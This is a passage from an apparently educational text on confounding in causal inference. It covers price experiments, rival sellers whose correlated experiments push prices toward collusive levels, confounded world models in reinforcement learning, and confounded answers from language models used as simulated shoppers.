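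An elasticity of −0.55 suggests that Uber could raise revenue by raising fares, but it measures only how people who have already opened the app respond to a brief change in the fare. If fares stayed high, some people would stop opening it. Castillo (2020), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing*, used Uber's experiments to account for this. Riders responded more strongly in the long run, though their elasticity was still between 0 and −1. Castillo also used the rounding of the surge multiplier to measure short-run responses in Houston in March and April 2017. Uber then stopped rounding the multiplier, which ended the natural experiment, just as managers who reacted more promptly would have ended the one at the nine European hotels.

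### What it costs to set prices at random

A seller can also deliberately make price changes that are unrelated to other influences on demand. Suppose the hotel in the trade-fair example tosses a coin every night to decide whether to charge 100 or 200 dollars. Trade fairs are then equally common at both prices, so the covariance in the omitted-variable formula is zero, apart from chance. Comparing average bookings at the two prices gives the true slope, and the analyst doesn't need to know that trade fairs exist.

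But the coin flip makes the hotel charge 100 dollars on half of its busy nights, and average revenue falls from 20,000 dollars a night to 17,000.

The hotel could instead keep its usual prices and add or subtract 10 dollars at random. This would cost an average of 40 dollars a night (0.4 × 10²), but bookings would differ by only 8 between the higher and lower prices, while they differ by 80 between quiet and busy nights. The hotel would need about 400 nights for the 8-booking difference to be twice its standard error. Adding or subtracting 40 dollars would take about 25 nights but cost 640 dollars a night. Either way, the total cost is about 16,000 dollars, less than the hotel earns on an average night.

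The analyst has to compare the nights when the coin flip raised the price with the nights when it lowered the price. A line fitted to all the prices and bookings in the 10-dollar experiment would still rise by about 0.75 bookings per dollar, because the usual prices rise with demand.

A seller who keeps learning can make the experiments smaller over time. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) cites earlier results that a seller without competitors does best when total experimentation grows with the square root of the number of periods. A hundred times as many periods would need only ten times as much experimentation.

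### Buyers who wait for the lower price

Online sellers often run *switchback* tests, which change the price for everyone from one period to the next. Choosing each period's price at random breaks the link between price and hidden demand, but customers may notice the changes and wait for a lower price. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) works out how much this distorts the results.

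A hypothetical shop would sell 80 − 3 × price units a day if its price never changed, so 50 units at 10 dollars and 53 at 9. During a test, it tosses a coin each day to choose between those two prices. Customers know this, and they value buying a day later 0.8 times as much as buying now.

A customer who values the product at x dollars more than its 10-dollar price gains x by buying today. Write w for the value of waiting. Tomorrow there is a one-half chance of gaining x + 1, and otherwise the customer faces the same choice again, so

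w = 0.8 × (½ × (x + 1) + ½ × w).

The customer is indifferent at x = 2, where w equals x. At 10 dollars, only the 44 customers who value the product at 12 dollars or more buy immediately. Nobody has a reason to wait on a 9-dollar day, so 53 of that day's new customers buy. The shop sees a difference of 9 units instead of 3.

If it can't tell new customers from those who waited, the error is even larger. Sales on 9-dollar days then average 62 units, because they include purchases by people who first looked on 10-dollar days, and the difference is 18 units.

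Wu and colleagues prove that the test's estimate equals the true slope times 1 + qγ/(1 − γ) when the seller counts only new customers, and times 1/q + γ/(1 − γ) when it counts all sales. The probability of the discount is q, and γ is the customers' patience, which is 0.8 in the example. These multipliers apply to small discounts in general, so neither a longer test nor a smaller discount removes the error.

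Such a mistake can lead the shop to change its price in the wrong direction. At 10 dollars, the true elasticity is −0.6, so a higher price would increase revenue. But the shop's estimate from the test is about −2, even when it counts only new customers, so the shop would cut its price.

The shop can't correct the estimate without knowing how patient its customers are. Impatient customers with a true slope of −9 would produce exactly the same sales, including the 62 units on 9-dollar days. Wu and colleagues show that adding a third price solves this problem. Suppose the shop charges 10 dollars on half of all days, and 9 and 8 dollars on a quarter each:

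| Price | Sales if the price never changed | Sales to new customers in the test | All sales in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 41 | 41 |
| 9 | 53 | 50 | 59 |
| 8 | 56 | 56 | 83 |

Sales to new customers differ by 6 units between 8 and 9 dollars and by 9 units between 9 and 10. The second difference is larger because customers have more to gain by waiting when the price is 10 dollars. With equally likely discounts, waiting adds twice as much to the upper difference as to the lower one. The 3-unit increase from 6 to 9 therefore equals the error in the lower difference, and subtracting it from 6 leaves a true effect of 3 units.

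The correction also works without separating new customers from old ones. Total sales differ by 24 units between 8 and 9 dollars and by 18 between 9 and 10. The gap between those differences is 6, and multiplying it by the probability of a discount, one half, again gives 3.

The correction assumes that customers know the odds of a discount and that demand is close to a straight line over the three prices. If demand curves, the method counts some of the curvature as waiting. The correction also makes the estimate noisier. In one simulation based on demand for Diet Coke, sales per customer fell by 0.119 for each one-unit increase in price. The typical error was 0.235 for the ordinary two-price estimate and 0.122 for the corrected estimate that used total sales. The correction roughly halved the error, but the error was still about as large as the effect. With less patient customers (γ = 0.5),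 the ordinary estimate was slightly more accurate.

### When rivals change their prices at the same time

Waiting customers make buyers look more sensitive to price than they are. Rivals' experiments can have the opposite effect. Suppose a seller's demand is

sales = a − b × own price + c × rival's price + noise

where b and c are positive, because some customers switch to the rival when the seller becomes more expensive. The seller randomises its own price but doesn't record the rival's. The rival's price is then the missing variable in the omitted-variable formula, which gives

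learned slope = −b + c × Cov(own price, rival's price) / Var(own price).

The seller's coin is unrelated to its customers' wishes, but that doesn't guarantee that it is unrelated to the rival's coin.

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) describes several ways sellers' price changes can become linked without any agreement between them. Many sellers use the same repricing software, which may update its clients' prices on a common schedule. Online marketplaces limit how often sellers can change prices, so sellers' updates may fall in the same periods. Platform-wide sales also move many prices at once.

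Suppose each seller switches between a high and a low price, and the gap between the two is the same for both sellers. The ratio in the formula is then the probability that the rival charges its high price when the seller does, minus the probability that the rival charges its high price when the seller charges its low one. If those probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent, the ratio is 0.5.

Wu and Zeevi simulate a market of two identical sellers in which a is 2.5, b is 1 and c is 0.4. If the rival's price typically moved half as far as the seller's own, each seller would learn a slope of −0.8 instead of −1. If the two prices were perfectly synchronised, it would learn −0.6. The learned slope would become positive only if the rival's price typically moved more than 2.5 times as far as the seller's own.

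A slope of −0.6 correctly predicts what happens when both sellers raise their prices together. It is wrong for a seller who raises its price alone, but both sellers will use it to choose their prices. Write k for the ratio. Revenue looks highest to a seller when its sales equal its price times the learned slope's absolute value, 1 − 0.4 × k. If both sellers charge the same price, each sells 2.5 − 0.6 × price, so prices settle at

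price = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4 × k).

| Ratio k | Learned slope | Price | Revenue per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.2 | 1.39 | 2.31 |
| 0 | −1 | 1.56 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 | 2.60 |

The competitive price, or *Nash equilibrium*, is 1.56, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. If the sellers colluded to maximise their combined revenue, they would choose 2.08. With perfectly synchronised experiments, the sellers reach 2.08 without communicating, and customers buy 20 per cent less than at the competitive price.

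Light and Wang prove a more general result for any number of sellers and for curved demand. Each seller repeatedly experiments around its current price, fits a straight line to the latest results, and moves toward the price that looks best. If buyers respond strongly enough to a seller's own price compared with its rivals' prices, and demand isn't too curved, prices settle where each seller acts as if its unrecorded rivals would partly follow its price changes. They settle at the competitive level if every seller records all its rivals' prices, or if the unrecorded rivals experiment independently. Even then, recorded prices must sometimes move separately, or the seller has the same problem as the hotel with its "busy night" column.

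When sellers track only some of their rivals' prices, they can end up charging less than the competitive level. Suppose two small sellers both track a large one but not each other. Their experimental price changes have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.8 with the large seller's. Once the small sellers adjust for the large seller's price, the remaining changes in their own prices tend to move in opposite directions, with a ratio of about −0.39. Each small seller then overestimates how sensitive its customers are to price and charges too little, even though all the original correlations were positive.

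### Sellers who ignore their rivals

Prices can also move together when sellers toss independent coins, because both adjust their prices as they learn. In the market with two identical sellers, suppose both raise their prices from 1 to 2 over the same period. Each seller's sales fall from 1.9 to 1.3, so each fits the line 2.5 − 0.6 × price and concludes that 2.08 is the best price. When both charge it, each sells 1.25 units, as the line predicted, so neither can detect the mistake from the new sales figures.

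Wu and Zeevi call sellers *oblivious* if they leave rivals' prices out of their demand models, and *informed* if they include them. In the simulations, two oblivious sellers used all their past data and added independent random changes to their prices. These changes shrank over time at the rate that works well for a seller without competitors. After 10,000 periods, one run was near the competitive price, another near the collusive price, and a third in between.

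Demand was noisy in all three runs, so noise alone does not guarantee competitive prices. Wu and Zeevi prove that independent experimentation does guarantee them if it never fades. The independent price changes eventually outweigh the earlier period in which prices rose together, and the learned slope approaches the true one. In this market, however, random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cost each seller about 0.4 per cent of its revenue at the competitive price for as long as it kept making them.

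Light and Wang's sellers can reach the competitive price even as their experiments shrink. This is probably because they discard old data after each round and keep the centre of their experiments fixed within a round, so earlier joint price movements don't affect the new estimates.

Wu and Zeevi argue that ignoring rivals' prices is not a reliable way for sellers to keep prices high. When the experiments fade, the seller whose price varies most learns to price well, while the others generally keep earning less than they would with their best responses. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more, which pushes prices back toward the competitive level. If one seller starts recording its rival's prices, it learns the true demand curve and can let its experiments fade, so it earns more than a rival that doesn't. In their analysis, recording rivals' prices is the better choice whatever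 the other sellers do.

That conclusion applies to sellers who can see every relevant price and use a demand model with the right form. Light and Wang point out that a seller on Amazon may also compete with other websites and local shops, whose prices are much harder to track.

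## Planning agents: models that omit what the past decision-maker saw

A seller who fits a demand curve and then picks the price that looks best on it is using a simple form of *model-based reinforcement learning*. In the general version, a program called an agent learns to predict the rewards that follow its actions, such as moves in a game or treatments for a patient, then plans with those predictions. Its training data are records of past decisions, so it can make the same mistake as the hotel's analyst.

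### Teddy bears and grizzlies

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) explain the problem with a small example in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. It can then hug the bear or run away. Hugging a teddy earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. In the past, the agent looked at the bear before choosing, and almost all the bears it hugged were teddies.

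Now the agent trains a model to predict its reward from its actions alone, without the type of bear as an input. Nearly every hug in the records earned 1, so the model predicts a reward close to 1 for going to the forest and hugging. Staying at home earns only 0.6, so the agent goes to the forest. Hugging every bear there would average 0.25, and even hugging teddies and running from grizzlies would average 0.5, less than staying at home.

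Write π(hug | teddy) for how often the past policy hugged a teddy. The model learns

learned reward = P(teddy | hug) × 1 + P(grizzly | hug) × (−0.5)

where

P(teddy | hug) = P(teddy) × π(hug | teddy) / (P(teddy) × π(hug | teddy) + P(grizzly) × π(hug | grizzly)).

The causal quantity, with do(hug) in place of hug, is

true reward = P(teddy) × 1 + P(grizzly) × (−0.5).

The two formulas use the same rewards and differ only in how they weight the bears. The past policy affects the weights in the first formula but doesn't appear in the second. Each part has a counterpart in the hotel with trade fairs:

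| Part of the formula | Forest | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden condition | Teddy or grizzly | Trade fair or quiet night |
| Action | Hug | Charge 200 dollars |
| Past policy | Hug almost only teddies | Charge 200 only during trade fairs |
| Probability of the good condition | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Same probability, given the action | Close to 1 | 1 |
| Learned result | Close to 1 | 160 bookings |
| True average result | 0.25 | 100 bookings |

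As with the store managers, records of better decisions mislead a model more. Suppose the past agent made the right choice with probability q, whichever bear it met. The learned reward for hugging is then 1.5 × q − 0.5, which exceeds the 0.6 for staying at home once q is above about 0.73. Rezende and colleagues calculated what models would learn from 500 randomly generated policies, and found that the better the policy, the more unrealistically optimistic the predictions.

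Knowing the true average for each action isn't enough to plan well either. In the forest, an agent that decides in advance whether to hug can earn at most 0.25, while one that waits to see the bear can earn 0.5. The hotel can earn at most $20,250 a night with a fixed price, but up to $22,500 if it checks for trade fairs before setting the price. A useful model therefore has to evaluate whole policies, including ones that respond to new information.

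### Why the model leaves out the bear

There can be good reason to leave the bear out of the model, even though the agent saw it. A real agent may see the world through a camera, and predicting every future image is slow and wastes effort on irrelevant details. Many systems therefore use a *partial model*, which predicts only selected quantities, such as rewards. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays go, chess and Atari games, is one example.

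As a general principle, Rezende and colleagues treat any information about the environment that the policy used but the model lacks as a confounder. This is true only when the information also helps to predict the result.

A model that generates every observation in turn avoids the problem, because it first predicts which bear appears and then what happens after a hug. A partial model also avoids it if the environment has no randomness, because the starting point and the actions then determine everything the agent will see.

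### Recording the intention as well as the action

The remedy is to give the model a variable through which all of the policy's information passed on its way to the action. One choice is the action the agent intended before the software added some randomness. Suppose the agent always intends to do the right thing, but one time in ten the software makes it do the opposite:

| Intended action | Actual action | Bear | Reward | Share of forest visits |
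|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | Teddy | 1 | 45% |
| Hug | Run | Teddy | 0 | 5% |
| Run | Hug | Grizzly | −0.5 | 5% |
| Run | Run | Grizzly | 0 | 45% |

An ordinary partial model averages over all the hugs and predicts 0.85. The corrected model learns that hugging earns 1 when the agent intended to hug and −0.5 when it intended to run. It also learns that each intention occurs half the time. Write z for the intention. The correct prediction is

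P(reward | do(action)) = sum over z of P(z) × P(reward | z, action),

which gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The model can also evaluate the plan of following the intention, which earns 0.5, so the agent correctly stays at home.

This works because the bear influences the action only through the intention. Among visits with the same intention, chance alone decides whether the agent hugs. Without this randomness, the agent would always do what it intended, so the data would have no visits with the same intention but different actions. The hotel could use its 10-dollar coin flips the same way if it also recorded its usual prices.

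Designers can choose other variables for z, such as the probabilities the policy assigned to each action, or the agent's entire internal state. More detailed variables let the model evaluate more kinds of plans, but they are harder to predict. If z is the intended action, the model can't evaluate a plan that depends on some other detail of what the agent saw. The agent would have to collect new data with a policy that used that detail.

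### Tests in mazes and games

Rezende and colleagues first tested trained models on the bear problem, using a search that looks ahead through possible actions and outcomes. The search found the best policy with every model except the uncorrected one. In another test, the past agent visited the forest half the time and chose correctly there 90 per cent of the time. A new policy trained entirely inside the uncorrected model had a predicted reward above 0.6 but earned less. A new policy trained with the corrected model earned the full 0.6, as predicted.

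MuZero's own search method suffered less from the missing information. Its estimate for going to the forest, before any choice about hugging, is the average reward the agent has earned there. That estimate is correct, and it makes the search less likely to explore the forest further. The misleading estimates for hugging outweigh it only after many simulated plans.

The researchers then used MiniPacman, a simplified version of Pac-Man with ghosts that move partly at random. They trained both kinds of model on games played by the same pretrained player. The uncorrected model led to visibly lower scores with both search methods. The corrected model combined with MuZero-style search produced a much better policy than the pretrained player's.

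The last test used a 3D maze shaped like a T, with food placed at random on the left or the right. A trained agent walks toward the food, so its turns reveal where the food is. The researchers gave each model a sequence of actions and a few opening images that didn't show the food. The corrected model generated food in about half of its predicted journeys, which matches the random placement of the food, while the uncorrected model generated it far too often.

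### When a person made the decisions

This remedy requires access to the agent's calculations. The agent's designers can choose a variable, record it, and make sure nothing else influences the action. Nobody can do this with a human manager's reasons for setting a price. Recording the manager's intended price would rarely help, because the hotel usually charges that price. The nine European hotels were unusual because they had recommended prices that reflected much of what their managers knew about demand.

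Learning a policy from a fixed set of records is called *offline reinforcement learning*. When the records omit something that influenced both the decisions and the results, researchers have three main options: bound the worst case, use proxies for the missing information, or use instrumental variables.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use bounds. Their starting point is that the records show what happened when the past decision-maker chose an action, but not what that action would have done on other occasions. If rewards can't fall below some known minimum, then

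average reward from always taking the action ≥ P(action) × average recorded reward after it + (1 − P(action)) × minimum reward.

If the past agent hugged only teddies, the bound for hugging is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. This equals the true average because hugging a grizzly is the worst possible outcome.

The hotel earned 32,000 dollars a night when it charged 200 dollars and 8,000 when it charged 100. Revenue can't be negative, so the minimum is zero:

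| Price charged every night | Guaranteed average revenue | True average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| 200 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 0 | 16,000 |

A hotel that maximised the guaranteed revenue would choose 200 dollars. It would avoid the untested 400-dollar price that the misleading demand line recommended.

However, the method favors actions that were common in the past, which can lead to the wrong choice. If only one night in ten had a trade fair, the guarantees would be 7,200 dollars for a price of 100 dollars and 3,200 for a price of 200. The hotel would charge 100 dollars and earn 9,200 a night, although charging 200 would earn 10,400. Bounds also provide little information when there are many possible prices, because each one appears in only a small share of the records.

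In a game, an action also affects what can happen later. Li and colleagues therefore apply the bound repeatedly, using a neural network to estimate the value of each action in each situation:

1. Take a recorded step and look at the action the past player chose. Set its target value to the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of the next situation.
2. Set the target for every other action to the minimum reward plus the discounted value of the worst situation that could follow.
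3. Adjust the network toward all of these targets.

Over many steps, the network averages the two kinds of target, weighted by how often the past player chose each action, which reproduces the bound.

The method was tested on 12 Atari games in which an expert player saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the learner couldn't see the opponent. The expert tended to hit the ball to the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so center shots looked more effective to the learner than they were. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the method averaged 1.04 across the games, while a standard learner trained on the expert's play averaged 0.10. The method beat the expert in seven games.

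These scores probably overstate the benefit of correcting for confounding. Being pessimistic about actions the expert rarely took can help any program that learns from someone else's play, even if nothing is hidden. A standard learner that practised directly on the partly hidden games also did badly within the limit of one million steps, but it usually began to improve after three million. The theory also assumes the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each step, but an opponent in Pong moves gradually across the screen.

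Prices are also harder than a few joystick movements because they can take many values. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the approach to continuous actions, but it uses the confounded records only to guide an agent that learns by trying actions itself.

### Proxies and instruments

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use a patient's earlier and current health measurements as proxies for frailty, which the doctor can see but the records omit. In their simulation of intensive care, an ordinary model predicted the next hour well, but its errors grew quickly over a nine-hour episode. The model corrected with proxies had smaller errors from the second hour onward, but the policy learned with it received only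 about 1.4 per cent more reward than the policy learned with the ordinary model.

The proof requires the hidden condition to persist, because earlier measurements contain no information about a condition that changes independently every hour. For a hotel, measurements from the first day of a week-long trade fair could reveal something about demand on the second, but measurements from earlier days would reveal nothing about demand from a one-night concert. The proof also requires certain probability tables to be invertible, so the recorded state needs as many possible values as the full state. The simulation has four recorded health states but eight combinations of health and frailty, so it can't meet this requirement as stated.

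*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, applies proxies to pricing in a simulation where the seller's best price is one minus a hidden measure of price sensitivity. It reports that even noisy proxies were good enough to correct the learned policy. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the proxy came close to revealing the hidden variable.

Instruments work for planning agents much as they do in demand estimation. Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use them to recover how actions change the environment. They assume that the equation for those changes has an additive form, much as Deep IV does.

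If none of these methods can determine the effect of an action, an agent can still compare several models that fit the records. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) uses disagreement between these models to measure uncertainty and makes the agent more cautious where they disagree. Alice's and Bob's models of hoodie sales, which fit the same records but recommended different prices, would be an extreme case of such disagreement.

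### Confounding and missing comparisons in recent world models

A *world model* predicts how an environment will respond to actions. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) study world models for agents that use language models to coordinate services such as payment and delivery. They prove that when a hidden factor influences both an action and its result, even the best predictor trained on observations has an error that more data can't remove. For the hotel, the predictions at both prices are wrong by 60 bookings, so the average squared error after an intervention is at least 3,600. When one service's output feeds into another, the error can grow, shrink or cancel out.

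Song and Cai's remedy is to look for responses that repeatedly follow an agent's own actions, with a consistent direction and delay. This helps rule out coincidences, but the same misleading pattern can also repeat if the agent acts because of something missing from the records.

Other world models make similar errors without a hidden confounder. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on experts pushing a block to a target. Experts who are far from the block nearly always move toward it, so a model can predict the next position without using the action. Such a model performed badly when the task was to avoid the block. In similar tests across several environments, predictions still got worse on new tasks when the models received the exact positions of objects instead of images, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The records also lack overlap,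 as the hotel's did even with a "busy night" column.

Robot models trained mostly on successful demonstrations can also predict success for actions that fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered actions, and trained four new models on the results. These models predicted success for between 30 and 43 per cent of 484 action sequences that had failed in simulation, compared with 80 per cent after ordinary training. One of the four also wrongly predicted failure for 38 per cent of successful sequences, up from 31 per cent.

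The kind of failure in the training data mattered. In a matched comparison, training on altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the predicted values of successful and failing actions, while training on the same number of new failures by the robot's own policy produced a gap of only 0.014. Altered demonstrations show what different actions do from the same starting point, much as a price experiment shows what different prices do under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues don't claim that confounding caused the original errors.

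Some work on planning assumes no confounding. For example, *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) assumes conditions under which a video model's predictions after an observed action equal the results of choosing that action. The assumption may hold for a robot that records everything its controller used to choose actions.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A related error can occur even when a model describes past decisions perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies *sequence models*, which predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do with words. A sequence model trained on an expert's actions and their results can imitate the expert by generating the next action. But if a program then feeds that action back into the model as if the expert had chosen it, the model treats the action as evidence of what the expert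 knew, even though nobody used that knowledge to choose it.

In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box contains the prize, because every box the expert opened did, although the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. They distinguish it from confounding in observational data because it arises when a model uses its own output as evidence.

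The mistake can persist even when the results contradict it. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies by six the odds that it, rather than any one of the others, is the best. A failure to pay out divides those odds by only three, so choosing a machine and losing doubles them.

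Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each approach. The model settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs when it treated its own choices as evidence, but found the best machine in all three when it learned only from the payouts.

A sequence model trained on the hotel's prices and bookings could make the same mistake. If it generated a price of 200 dollars, it would predict 160 bookings, as if that price meant there was a trade fair. It might then keep charging 200 dollars on later nights, even after bookings had fallen to 40. The error would be smaller if the model's input also showed whether there was a trade fair.

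One way to prevent the error is to let the model act during training and ask the expert what to do next. This teaches the model to respond to the results of its actions without treating the actions as clues. Old records alone aren't enough for this. If the model chooses 100 dollars where the manager chose 200, the record doesn't include what would have happened next. Continuing from another record that starts with 100 dollars would bring the confounding back, because that record may come from a quiet night. Ortega and colleagues point out that old records would still not be enough even if they contained every possible sequence of actions and results.

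## Language models as simulated shoppers: when a price in the prompt implies other facts

A company that doesn't want to experiment on its customers can use a language model to simulate them. The researcher gives the model a product description and a price, and asks whether it would buy. Several firms already sell this kind of market research. The answers can be confounded as in the earlier cases, even though the researcher picks the prices and hidden demand can't influence them. Language models learn from text about a world where shops set the prices, so a model can treat the price in a prompt as evidence about the shop, much as a sequence model can treat its own action as evidence of what an expert knew.

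In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) compared simulated shoppers with real people. They took a top-selling product from each of 40 grocery categories, such as a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26, and gave it 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would buy the product, repeating the question 50 times at each price. They also surveyed about 1,000 Americans, who each answered the same question for all 40 products at randomly chosen prices.

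People were less likely to buy at higher prices, while the model's purchases rose with the price at first and then fell. A price of zero is unusual and might distort a model's responses, but the pattern remained when that price was excluded.

### What the model fills in

Randomizing prices works in a survey because the respondents' circumstances are set before the researcher draws a price. Today's draw can't change what someone paid for Coca-Cola last month or what Pepsi costs in their local shop. When a language model simulates a shopper, it has to make up these details, and the price is one of the few clues in the prompt, so the details can depend on the price.

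Gui and Toubia gave the model sentences with blanks to see what details it would make up. In separate prompts, they stated today's price and asked what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost, and how many days remained until the product expired. All three answers rose with today's price. In a longer prompt that also included questions about the customer, the price was related to the model's answer about how often the customer had bought the product before.

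The omitted-variable formula shows how such guesses could reverse the slope. Suppose each extra dollar on the price lowers the chance of buying by 10 percentage points. Each extra dollar on a rival product raises it by 8 points, and each extra dollar that the customer paid last time raises it by 6. If the model assumes that both of these other prices are 80 cents higher whenever today's price is a dollar higher, the chance of buying changes by

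−10 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.8 × 6 = +1.2 points.

Neither guess would be enough to reverse the sign alone. (These numbers are invented.)

The expiry dates suggest that a low price may also reduce simulated demand by implying that the milk is about to go off, which would be a good reason not to buy it. Real buyers also use price as a sign of quality, but this effect was weak or undetectable in the experiments with sweets and restaurant meals.

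The answers in the blanks show what the model associates with price, but not what it used to decide whether to buy. In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) looked for more direct evidence by repeating the study with the larger GPT-4o and asking it to reason in writing before answering. Demand again rose and then fell. In its reasoning, the model treated a price of zero as a possible pricing error, so the simulated shopper declined to buy. This explains the low demand at a price of zero, but not why demand in the original study kept rising as the price increased from there.

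### One prompt, two questions

The prompt "The product is priced at 6 dollars. Would you buy it?" has two possible meanings. One is how often customers buy when they come across the product at 6 dollars, P(buy | price). The other is how often they would buy if someone set the price to 6 dollars and changed nothing else, P(buy | do(price)). The researcher wants the second probability, but most of the text a model learns from describes the first situation.

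Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts *ambiguous* if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. No model can then answer both correctly, because it receives identical words for both. They conclude that the problem will persist in future models as long as researchers use ambiguous prompts. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, since a capable model might guess that someone who asks about a price is running a study, and always answer the question a researcher would mean.

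More detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. In Gui and Toubia's example, a customer has just read an article about sugar and health and sees regular Coke, labeled with 39 grams of sugar per can, at $4.99. The researcher might have varied the price, the article or the sugar label, and the prompt doesn't indicate which.

### Adding facts about the shopper and the shop

An analyst with real sales records would try to record the confounders, and a researcher using a language model can write them into the prompt. Gui and Toubia had the model invent 500 customers for each product, with details such as age, income and occupation, then asked it whether each customer would buy at each price. Because a customer's details stayed the same at every price, the model could no longer infer them from the price. The demand curve looked more like the human one, but this did not fully solve the problem.

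The researchers then also fixed the price of a rival drink at 8.26 dollars, the regular price of the Coca-Cola. The simulated customers bought the Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise, so the demand curve became a step at 8.26 dollars. Many real shoppers never check the other brand's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it the deciding factor, an effect psychologists call *focalism*.

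Adding a fact to the prompt to control for confounding therefore changes how the simulated shopper behaves. Ordinary data analysis doesn't have this problem, because adding a column to a hotel's records can't change how past guests behaved.

Gui and Toubia measured this drawback using a second group of people, who had taken a repeat of the pricing survey and also answered many questions about themselves. They added these personal details to the prompts in 12 stages. The error is the average gap between the simulated and human chances of buying, across all products and prices, so 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

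| Details in the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic and political details | 0.225 |
| Plus a score for how easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| Plus impatience and attitudes to risk and loss (19 details) | 0.148 |
| Plus financial knowledge, habits and environmental views (25 details) | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits (30 details) | 0.193 |

Adding the spending score cut the error by more than half, but most of the later additions increased it. Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism may explain the increase. However, they report only one order of adding the details, so particular traits may have caused the increase, rather than the length of the list.

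### Telling the model that the prices are random

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt, which they call *unblinding*. Researchers usually hide the design of an experiment from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the answers they think the researcher wants. Gui and Toubia argue that with a language model, the benefits of hiding the design may not justify the confounding it creates. In their new prompt, they state that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw.

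This reduced GPT-4o mini's error from 0.532 to 0.397. It also reduced the error of every other OpenAI model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

An error of 0.397 is still very large. A model that put the chance of buying at one half for every product and price could not have an error above 0.5, so the original prompt did worse than that. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people bought 44 per cent of the time in the repeat of the survey, so a model that never bought anything would have had an error of about 0.44. The prompts with personal details had much smaller errors than the unblinded one, although the two tests used different groups of people and the figures are only roughly comparable.

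Besides mentioning randomness, the new prompt describes the model as an expert in predicting customers rather than as a customer. It also gives the price range, which runs from zero to twice the regular price, so the midpoint is the regular price. Some of the improvement could come from the new role or from this clue.

Kong and colleagues' version avoids the first of these problems. Their model still plays a participant, but an added introduction explains that the survey shows products at 11 price levels, from 0 to 200 per cent of the regular price. With this introduction, GPT-4o's demand fell steadily, from nearly 100 per cent at the lowest prices to about 40 per cent at the highest. In its written reasoning, the model now took a price of zero to mean that the product was free. They found the same pattern in GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. All five models reproduced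 the human result only when the prompt described the survey's design.

Even when its demand curve slopes downward, GPT-4o's simulated shopper seems to buy far too often. Its chance of buying was about 40 per cent even at twice the regular price, while the people in the repeat survey bought 44 per cent of the time on average over all prices.

People may also have had an advantage in the original comparison. Each answered 40 questions, with some products free and others at double their usual price, so they could easily have worked out that the prices were made up. The model received one question at a time. Gui and Toubia acknowledge this difference, and a survey that asked each person about only one product would show how much it matters.

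### Training on human answers

Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o mini on the answers from their human survey. They divided the products into four groups, such as drinks and household goods, and tested each model on a group it hadn't trained on. In a second version, they added 10,000 Amazon purchases to the training data. These records include no cases where a customer saw a product and didn't buy it, so a model trained on them learns to output "purchase" at any price.

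| Training | Survey only, plain question | Survey only, design described | With Amazon data, plain question | With Amazon data, design described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned with plain prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Fine-tuned with the design described | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.120 |

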